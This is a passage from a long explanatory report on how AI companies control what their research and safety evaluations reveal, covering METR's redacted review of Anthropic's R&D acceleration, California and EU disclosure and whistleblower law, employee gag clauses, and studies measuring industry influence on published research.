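On 15 October, two days after the Reuters article, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company supplied six METR employees with equipment and workspace but could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

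METR set out the terms more precisely on 5 November, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

"Any non-public information" is very broad, since it covers an embarrassing test result as well as a valuable training method, but METR's right to disclose limits it. If Anthropic had removed something merely because it was unflattering, METR could have told readers that a finding depended on missing evidence and declined to endorse Anthropic's reason. This is better than the protection OpenAI described because it concerns a redaction's importance rather than its length.

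The agreement also leaves open who can do the evaluations. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, only free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR needs Anthropic's permission to do another study.

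### When the evidence of risk is a trade secret

In its November study, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. Such a speedup matters for safety because a company whose models improve themselves faster and faster may have little time to notice and fix problems.

If a company's models start to improve twice as fast, AI may be doing more of the research, or the company may have bought more chips. To tell which, an evaluator needs to know how much computing the company used at each stage of training and how much the models improved as a result. A competitor would want the same figures, because they show which kinds of training are worth paying for. OpenAI removed the computing scale from its GPT-4 chart for a similar competitive reason.

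Anthropic gave METR a lot of this evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes training measurements, computing use, scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

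Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. That reason covers both commercial and safety concerns, as does Anthropic's policy on capabilities research. METR marked the redactions, included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

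The main evidence left for readers is an index that combines benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimates from it were:

| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

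From these figures alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had sped up slightly or that its pace had nearly tripled. METR's estimate of a factor of about two is close to the main estimate, but readers can't see how well the redacted evidence supports it. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence does. METR was more cautious, writing that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. Other specialists might therefore have interpreted the same evidence differently.

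Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already made the general argument in her own name in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that the field has no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, so talk of "auditing" is premature. Accountants can certify a company's books without publishing every receipt because they share rules for adding them up, but AI evaluators have no such rules, and others can improve their methods only by seeing the evidence. Anthropic answers that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Both arguments are sound, so using a trusted evaluator with redactions is only a compromise.

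Some information that companies leave out is much less sensitive. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

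The difference matters because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public sentence accurately described its best guess but left out most of its doubt. Trade secrecy probably does not explain the omission, since the company could also have redacted the doubt from METR's account and apparently did not.

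### What the law requires companies to publish

California and the European Union have turned part of these voluntary promises into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a report on each new model before or when they deploy it. If a developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Making a model available to others counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company that released a public preview three weeks before its report, as Google did, would therefore find the delay hard to defend.

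The EU's AI Act requires companies to give more information to regulators than to the public. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content. Some open models are exempt from other duties, but not from this one. Providers must also keep technical documentation ready for the EU's AI Office, including the model's size and the computing used to train it, both of which OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report. For the most capable models, companies that follow a voluntary code of practice also send the AI Office a detailed risk report and publish a summary where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

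| | California's SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets about risk | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Under the code, a summary of the risk report if the risks call for one |
| What officials get | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company, and reports of critical safety incidents | Technical documentation on request, risk reports and reports of serious incidents |
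| What companies may withhold from the public | Trade secrets, and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Under the code, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Duty to explain cuts | Describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years | None in the code for the public summary |

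California's requirement that companies explain their redactions is the closest of these rules to METR's terms. But a company only has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, not whether its conclusion depends on that information. The requirement also covers only redactions, so a company that leaves an awkward result out of its summary doesn't have to explain the omission, although the law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

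The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers harms on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Such a report would not have to include OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, or a study of chatbots that confirm false beliefs.

Neither law gives outside evaluators a right to publish. California requires developers to describe the extent of evaluators' involvement, but not to release what the evaluators wrote. The European code asks companies to send the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the companies negotiate those agreements themselves.

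## What happens when authors resist, and what review cannot stop

Outside evaluators can negotiate publication terms before they start work, but employees usually accept a company's terms when they take the job, before they have any findings to protect. If the company later refuses to let them publish a paper, they can resist in several ways, but most of these have far worse consequences for them than missing a conference.

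### Why authors usually obey

In most of the United States, including California, a company can dismiss an employee at any time for almost any reason the law does not forbid. It can therefore punish an author who submits a paper without permission, even if the employment contract has no clause about papers. British employees generally have more protection, but disobeying a clear instruction can still be a fair reason for dismissal.

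The company usually also owns the paper, because American and British law normally give an employer the copyright in what staff write as part of their job. arXiv considers removing a paper only if the submitter had no right to license it, and the company may be able to argue this when an employee posts a paper it refused to approve. But copyright covers the wording, not the idea, so an outsider who knows the result can write it up in their own words.

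Employees must also keep the company's unpublished information confidential, normally even after they leave. A non-disparagement clause goes further and forbids criticism even if every fact in it is already public. A former employee who reveals that Gemini lost to GPT-4 in an internal test breaches confidentiality. One who cites a published benchmark and calls Gemini a disappointment does not, but could still breach a non-disparagement clause.

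Researchers' dependence on the company's computers can matter as much as their contract. A mathematician who leaves can still write out a proof from memory, but someone who studied a million private conversations can't rerun the study or answer a reviewer's question about it, even if they remember the main result.

A company's contracts may deter people from speaking out even if it never sues anyone. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. The threat gave them a strong reason to keep quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the term and released former employees from it.

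### The protest at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who worked on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned from Google DeepMind on 20 October 2026 over Google's military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her parting letter, which urged colleagues to "stay human". She then criticised Google in interviews, although her contract banned her from criticising the company for life. She had been ready to lose her job, but she now risked a lawsuit, and "being sued by Google is different", she said in an interview for *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

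Her colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. The Washington Post reported their protest on 3 November, after examining one contract and interviewing two employees. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of staff had joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Staff worried that the clause could stop them from warning the public about the technology they were building.

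A Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. A spokesperson said Google had also changed its contracts for new employees. It seems to have removed only the part that extended the ban beyond the end of employment, as Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) both report. The IBTimes UK article adds that existing contracts stayed as they were. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* instead describes the change as removing the agreement from new contracts.

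Neither concession helps authors whose papers are in review, because they still work at Google. Former employees gain more, but an executive's statement is less secure than an amended contract, since a later executive could take a different view. Staff therefore wanted Google to change the old contracts too.

Google probably could not have enforced the clause against every kind of criticism. British law voids any agreement that stops a worker from making a legally protected disclosure. But it doesn't protect all criticism, so an employee would have to work out in advance whether a statement was protected, and would face one of the world's richest companies in any legal dispute. One DeepMind employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Liguori made a similar point in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'*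 (2026), distinguishing "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries".

### What an author can do

Appealing is the least risky way for an author to resist. If the appeal succeeds, the whole paper comes out and nobody loses a job. But appeals take time, and a company can win by answering slowly until a conference deadline passes. An appeal also works only if someone with the power to reverse the decision has a reason to read it. Timnit Gebru wrote a six-page reply to her reviewers and received only a request to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper.

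Appealing to a company's leaders may not help. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the researcher Alex Turner describes sending Demis Hassabis, then the laboratory's chief executive, a proposal about Google's dealings with the Pentagon. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it before Google signed the deal. Turner was objecting to a contract rather than a refused paper, but an author would probably face the same problem, because the people who receive the appeal may have made the decision themselves or work closely with those who did.

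Authors who accept the edits keep their jobs and can publish the paper under the company's name. How much the public loses depends on what the lawyers cut. Authors can sometimes restore the original wording later, as Nicholas Carlini and his co-authors apparently did, but a missing finding is harder to restore because by then other researchers have read and cited the paper without it.

Outside co-authors can publish without the company's name, as Emily Bender did with "Stochastic Parrots". If the paper relies on public sources or models that anyone can use, nearly all of its content can still be published this way. The company's staff lose the credit, which may be what they most need for their next job, and readers can't tell that people with inside knowledge of the technology helped write the paper. Confidential evidence remains confidential after the names are removed, and the outside authors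 could face legal trouble for publishing it.

Leaks can expose almost anything, including the draft, the reviewers' emails and the rules they followed. Much of what outsiders know about Google's sensitive-topics review comes from leaks. But a leaked fragment is hard to check, and companies watch for unusual copying, as Google did in Margaret Mitchell's case.

OpenAI has dismissed researchers over smaller disclosures than a leak to the press. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company fired two researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI considered some of the remaining material confidential. Researchers can easily break a rule against such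 sharing, because asking outsiders to comment on a draft is ordinary academic practice.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three more researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had shared it with an outside AI safety organisation. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026). That timing isn't evidence that OpenAI fired them for their opinions, and a company has to be able to punish staff who give away its secrets. But the dismissals will make others at OpenAI more careful about what they tell evaluators, who depend on employees to explain what a test left out.

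An employee who resigns loses their salary, any shares they have not yet earned, and access to the evidence. Resigning mostly frees them to share opinions. Liguori could explain why she thought Google's military work was wrong, and the staff who left OpenAI over its publishing limits could describe the pressure they felt, but none of them could submit a dataset to a journal after the company had refused to release it. A resignation can also make it easier for people who stay to speak up. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and criticised its safety practices, several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns.

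### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of danger or wrongdoing. They differ most in which kinds they cover and in whether a worker may report to the public.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | UK Employment Rights Act 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Staff of frontier AI developers whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks | Workers, including former ones and many contractors | Workers, including former ones |
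| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law in listed fields and, since August 2026, of the AI Act | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage and cover-ups |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company | The company or a public authority | The employer, a lawyer or a listed regulator |
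| Going public | Not covered | Allowed if authorities fail to act in time, or in some urgent or risky cases | Allowed under stricter conditions, and not for personal gain |
| Contracts that forbid a protected report | The developer may not make or enforce them | Workers cannot sign the right away | Void to that extent |

An older, broader California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency. SB 53 adds protection for reporting some dangers that may not break any law. It also requires the largest developers to give the employees it covers an anonymous way to report a concern inside the company, and to send them monthly updates on the company's response.

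These differences would matter if, for example, a study found that a chatbot encourages some vulnerable users to harm themselves. A British author could argue that the chatbot endangers someone's health, but a Californian author would struggle to use SB 53 because the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly.

Most of the disputed papers in this field would not qualify for whistleblower protection anywhere, because they don't report wrongdoing or danger. They include findings that Gemini does worse than GPT-4 or that an old algorithm arranges a chip better than a new one, and a survey that management finds too gloomy. A company may have suppressed such work for poor reasons, but whistleblower law gives the researchers very little help.

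Even a protected report is a poor substitute for publication. A regulator can act on a reasonable suspicion, order the company to hand over documents and keep the employee's name private. American trade-secret law also protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected breach of law, but not people who publish the same secret in a preprint. But the regulator may never publish the evidence, so other scientists can't test it and engineers at other companies can't learn from it. The law protects the employee from retaliation but doesn't help get the paper approved.

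### Boycotts and petitions

Academics tried to pressure Google after it forced Gebru out. Conferences rely on volunteers to review submissions, and in December 2020 some of these volunteers refused to review Google's papers until it changed its position. By then, 1,600 Google employees and more than 2,600 outside supporters had signed a protest statement, according to VentureBeat.

Refusing to review Google's papers was a poorly targeted protest. Google was the largest contributor to AI conferences, so a large boycott would have been disruptive, but mostly for conference organisers and for Google researchers who had nothing to do with the decision. Google could still have posted papers on arXiv, and a successful boycott would have removed the independent check on them while leaving the company's own review in place.

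In March 2021 the conference that had accepted "Stochastic Parrots" suspended Google's sponsorship. Two months later Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, which support underrepresented researchers in the field, said they would stop taking Google's money. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic, turned down a $60,000 Google research award. The money can't have mattered to Google, whose search business was then earning that much about every 18 seconds, but its standing with people it wanted to hire probably did.

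In early 2021 Google promised its staff clearer review rules, and that May it said it would double its AI ethics team to 200 people. The effect of the boycotts is hard to separate from that of anger among Google's own employees, who had more power to disrupt its work. The pressure did not produce lasting openness, and within two years Google had begun to hold back AI papers to benefit its products.

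The campaigns of 2026 were mainly about military contracts and the pace of AI development. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reports that hundreds of Google employees signed a letter in April asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google signed the Pentagon deal anyway. In 2018, a similar revolt led Google to give up Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage (Nolan, 2026).

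DeepMind staff in Britain then sought to unionise. Fortune (2026) reports that 98% of the union members who voted backed the bid, though the vote did not measure opinion across the laboratory. A different union, Prospect, later won the right to speak to Google's British staff under new workplace rules, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*. Unions could help authors by bargaining for everyone over an appeal process or a contract clause, so that nobody has to risk a career to raise the subject.

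OpenAI's researchers had more success with their own employer. Curi reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI attributed its policy positions to what it was seeing in its own technology. Political backlash and safety incidents were also pushing the company in that direction, so the researchers may be overstating their influence.

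Sought-after researchers have power because they are scarce. A company that has offered someone a pay package worth hundreds of millions of dollars will hesitate to lose that person over a post. Curi notes that the companies largely let such researchers boast about their work and attack competitors on X. A DeepMind paper, by contrast, needs several approvals, and a junior author whose manuscript is refused has much less bargaining power. The clearest change for rank-and-file staff in 2026 was Google's change to its new contracts, made after one engineer publicly broke the rule and dozens of others asked about it.

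### Is the company really a gatekeeper?

A company's publication review can block the company's own drafts, but it can't stop a university, a rival or a developer that gives its models away from publishing the same idea. So how well a refusal works depends on whether anyone else can get the same result.

When OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024, it explained that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason through a problem before answering. It published charts showing that o1 improved with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the details of how it trained the model, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

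On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model with similar abilities, along with a paper explaining how it had trained it. The central method is fairly simple. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program scores each one, for example by checking it against the known solution to a mathematics question. The training then compares each score with the rest of the group:

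Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i, and sd(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores in the group vary. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training, which requires no demonstrations of how to reason, makes the model more likely to produce answers with positive values and less likely to produce the others.

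DeepSeek first tried this on a model without giving it any worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, close to the 74.4% that DeepSeek listed for the September version of o1. On the same day that DeepSeek announced R1, another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced a reasoning model trained with related methods.

DeepSeek may not have found exactly what OpenAI was hiding. Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. That would make the discovery less independent, though DeepSeek could not simply have copied o1's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's lead was also longer than 130 days, because it must have had the method for some time before it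 announced o1.

Still, 130 days is less than DeepMind's six-month embargo. OpenAI had shortened the wait by announcing that the approach worked, so rivals knew where to spend their computing budgets. It is hard for a company to keep a method secret for long while showing customers what it does.

People also carry knowledge between companies. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that key employees of the start-up Thinking Machines returned in January 2026 to OpenAI, where they had worked before. Confidentiality duties forbid such people to hand over documents or secret recipes, but they still know what they have learned about which ideas fail. California makes the problem worse for employers because it doesn't enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. In Britain, DeepMind has reportedly paid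 some departing staff not to work for a rival for up to a year, which delays the transfer of knowledge.

When researchers change jobs, their knowledge reaches competitors before it reaches the public, if it reaches the public at all. A researcher who joins a rival can use what she knows about training on her first day, but she still needs her new employer's permission to publish a paper on it. Refusing permission to publish may therefore most hurt universities and small companies, which can't afford to hire her.

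DeepSeek was able to work out a way to train a reasoning model because mathematics problems and computer chips are available to anyone who can pay for them. Rivals cannot independently arrive at findings that depend on a company's private records, such as OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning among ChatGPT users.

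## Measuring what review removes, and proposals to make it accountable

When a company blocks a paper that uses its private records, outsiders usually never learn that the paper existed. The known cases come from leaks, lawsuits and resignations, so they are a poor sample. Journalists hear about papers whose authors were angry, well connected or about to leave, but not about papers on dull subjects by contented authors.

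Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that the leaks so far probably indicate a much larger volume of suppressed research. That is plausible, but nobody knows what share of suppressed work leaks, so the total can't be estimated.

A list of refused papers would also miss any research that was stopped before there was a paper to refuse. The same article reports that four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents about children who used the company's virtual-reality products. They alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data. Meta said any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

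### Two companies with the same public record

Suppose outsiders classify each company's papers as favourable to its products or not. Company A finishes 75 studies, 60 of them favourable, and publishes all 75. Company B looks harder for problems and finishes 120 studies, 60 of them favourable. It publishes all the favourable ones but only 15 of the others. Each company has then published 75 papers, 80% of them favourable.

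Let p be the share of finished studies that are favourable and q the share of unfavourable studies that the company publishes. If it publishes every favourable study, the favourable share of its published papers is:

s = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If 80% of Company A's findings are favorable to its products and it publishes everything, then 80% of its published findings are favorable. Company B reaches the same 80% if only half of its findings are favorable but its reviewers block three-quarters of the unfavorable ones. Outsiders see only the 80%, so they can't tell whether a company has good products or strict reviewers.

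A hypothetical Company C has products with the same problems as B's, but its researchers expect refusals, so they don't start the 45 studies that B's reviewers would have blocked.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable studies finished | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Unfavourable studies finished | 15 | 60 | 15 |
| Papers refused | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Papers published | 75 | 75 | 75 |
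| Favourable share of published papers | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the companies had to reveal how many papers they refused, outsiders could tell Company B from Company A. They still couldn't tell Company C from Company A, even though the public knows as little about C's problems as about B's.

### What companies and universities write about

Researchers have tried to get around this by comparing companies with universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues classified 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability, with the help of an OpenAI model.

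They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of AI, such as "clinician" and "misinformation". A paper with half its authors at a company counted as half a company paper. By this measure, 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with such uses. The table shows some of the subjects, with each count as a share of the group's papers on generative AI:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
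|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including invented answers | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

If the companies had matched the universities' overall rate, they would have published about 26 more papers on these subjects in five years. That gap is small, and universities also neglected the subjects, even though most of their papers don't go through company review. Much of the neglect must therefore have causes other than company review, such as funding, fashion or a lack of data. But companies have records of how people use their products, so one might have expected them to publish more on these subjects than universities did.

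Suppression alone doesn't explain the differences between subjects either. Companies devoted twice as large a share of their writing to accuracy as universities did, even though a chatbot's invented answers are embarrassing, probably because customers complain about those answers and companies profit from fixing them.

Strauss and colleagues also found that companies had largely left research on ethics and bias to universities. Google's sensitive-topics review covered bias in its own services, so internal review may be part of the reason. But the same pattern would appear if companies had stopped hiring people to study bias, and a keyword search can't show what a paper concluded or what reviewers cut from it.

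### Who works for companies and who takes their money

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, give an idea of how many papers publication review could affect. They examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of these, 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation, and in 2024 the figure was more than a third. Only 2.7% came entirely from company authors, so most papers that might need a company's permission also involve a university or other research institute. Bosten and Kleinberg did not compare the findings of papers with and without company authors, so their figures do not measure how review changes what is published.

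Funding data reveal no more about what review removes. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded AI papers increasingly cite one another. But their data end in 2022, before Google began to hold papers back for the sake of its products, and citations can't show what an author deleted.

There is better evidence of bias in social media research, which involves some of the same companies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49%, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but only 20% of the articles disclosed any such tie. Such ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work.

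Internal review probably explains little of this, because only 8% of the articles had a company employee as an author. An academic who once received a Meta grant doesn't normally need Meta's approval for a later paper. The companies' choice of whom to support is a more likely cause, but Bak-Coleman and West's team could not tell whether the ties changed scientists' interests or companies picked scientists whose interests already suited them. Journals' own checks were also less independent than they looked. Of the papers with an academic editor, 35% had one with recent company ties, and none of the published papers disclosed those ties.

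### What developers leave out of their reports

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, come closer to measuring what companies omit. They compared 186 reports that developers released alongside their models with 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. The developers' reports averaged 0.77, and the outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

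The method creates part of that gap. Reuel and colleagues found the outside sources by searching for evaluations of these subjects, so a developer that had written nothing about bias could score zero for it, but an outsider could not.

The change over time is more convincing. Developers' average score for reporting environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The two quarters include different developers and few models, but Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting declined across successive models from the same developers. These developers had reported the costs before, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why they later reported less.

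In ten interviews that Reuel and colleagues held with people at model developers, one interviewee said of bias that "it's something we downplay", given the political climate. Another said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common this is. The interviewee who spoke about bias also said that companies often run such evaluations only if they help sell the product or if regulation requires them. Some results may therefore be missing because nobody ran the evaluation, rather than because a reviewer removed them.

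### The comparison with drug trials

Medicine has much better measurements of company influence, because drug trials resemble one another and most reports name the funder. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. It combined 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Together they covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

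| What sponsored studies had | Frequency relative to other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

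A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The result on harms comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to show a difference. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who receives the treatment, so companies don't simply run worse trials.

These ratios combine the effects of everything a sponsor might do. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways, taken from the Cochrane review, that a sponsor could influence results, including how it frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data and words the conclusions. A company may also test mainly the drugs it already expects to work. Cochrane found no difference in selective outcome reporting (leaving some of a trial's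 results out of the published report). That is mildly reassuring about edits to published papers, but not about trials that companies never published.

Cochrane found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in unsponsored ones, which is the closest parallel to Google's edits in 2020. Lawyers or managers who soften a conclusion but leave the data alone would produce this pattern, though so would authors who want to please a sponsor.

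Sponsors are usually involved long before anyone writes a manuscript. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 company-sponsored trials in *The Lancet* and found only one in which academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or a contractor. Better rules for the final review would still have left the sponsors of the other 68 trials with considerable influence.

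Sharing the cost with another funder might help. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92.1% of trials funded only by companies favoured the sponsor's product, compared with about 80% of trials with mixed funding. But companies may be more willing to share the cost of testing a less promising treatment, and a sample of highly cited trials will include many successes.

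Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, compares research that OpenAI did not release with the failed trials that drug companies left unpublished for decades. Unreleased AI research is probably harder to trace, because the patients and doctors in a drug trial know that it took place, while two employees can study a million chatbot conversations without anyone outside the company knowing.

AI researchers often disclose who funded their work. Gnewuch and Ruas identified funding sources for 61% of the conference papers they studied from 2018 to 2022, mainly from the acknowledgements. But Bosten and Kleinberg note that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences in their sample, does not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. They propose a short statement or checkbox for doing so. This would make a Cochrane-style comparison easier, though it would not reveal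 which papers companies had refused to release.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The best-known reform proposals come from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) appeared in May 2021, a few months after Google parted with Gebru and Mitchell. It makes six recommendations:

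1. Authors should state what their paper contributes, what its consequences might be and how much computing it used.
2. Researchers should discuss possible consequences with colleagues throughout a project.
3. Research leaders should review consequences early, when it is still easy to change the plan.
4. They should commend researchers who identify risks.
5. Conferences and journals should assess how seriously a paper considers its consequences.
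6. They should send risky papers to a separate panel with experts from several fields.

These recommendations mainly address careless publication, not suppression. Elsewhere in the paper, the Partnership suggests that authors might also report "any corporate edits that the paper underwent", but leaves open how anyone would enforce this. Enforcement is difficult because the company also reviews the disclosure, so reviewers who can remove the word "YouTube" from a paper can also remove the sentence reporting that edit.

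The clearest adopter of Partnership on AI's publication guidelines was Meta, in 2022. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says the company was following the guidelines for researchers by releasing its development notes, including a full logbook. Partnership on AI's *Recommendations in Practice* adds that Meta disclosed how much computing the model had needed. *Progress Through Partnership*, Partnership on AI's timeline of its first ten years, names no other user of the guidelines.

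Meta mainly followed the advice on disclosure, but it later became less open. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest release in their sample. Conferences had been experimenting with ethics reviews, but Srikumar et al. (2022), in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, wrote that these efforts had "yet to be widely adopted".

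### Criteria, names, reasons and deadlines

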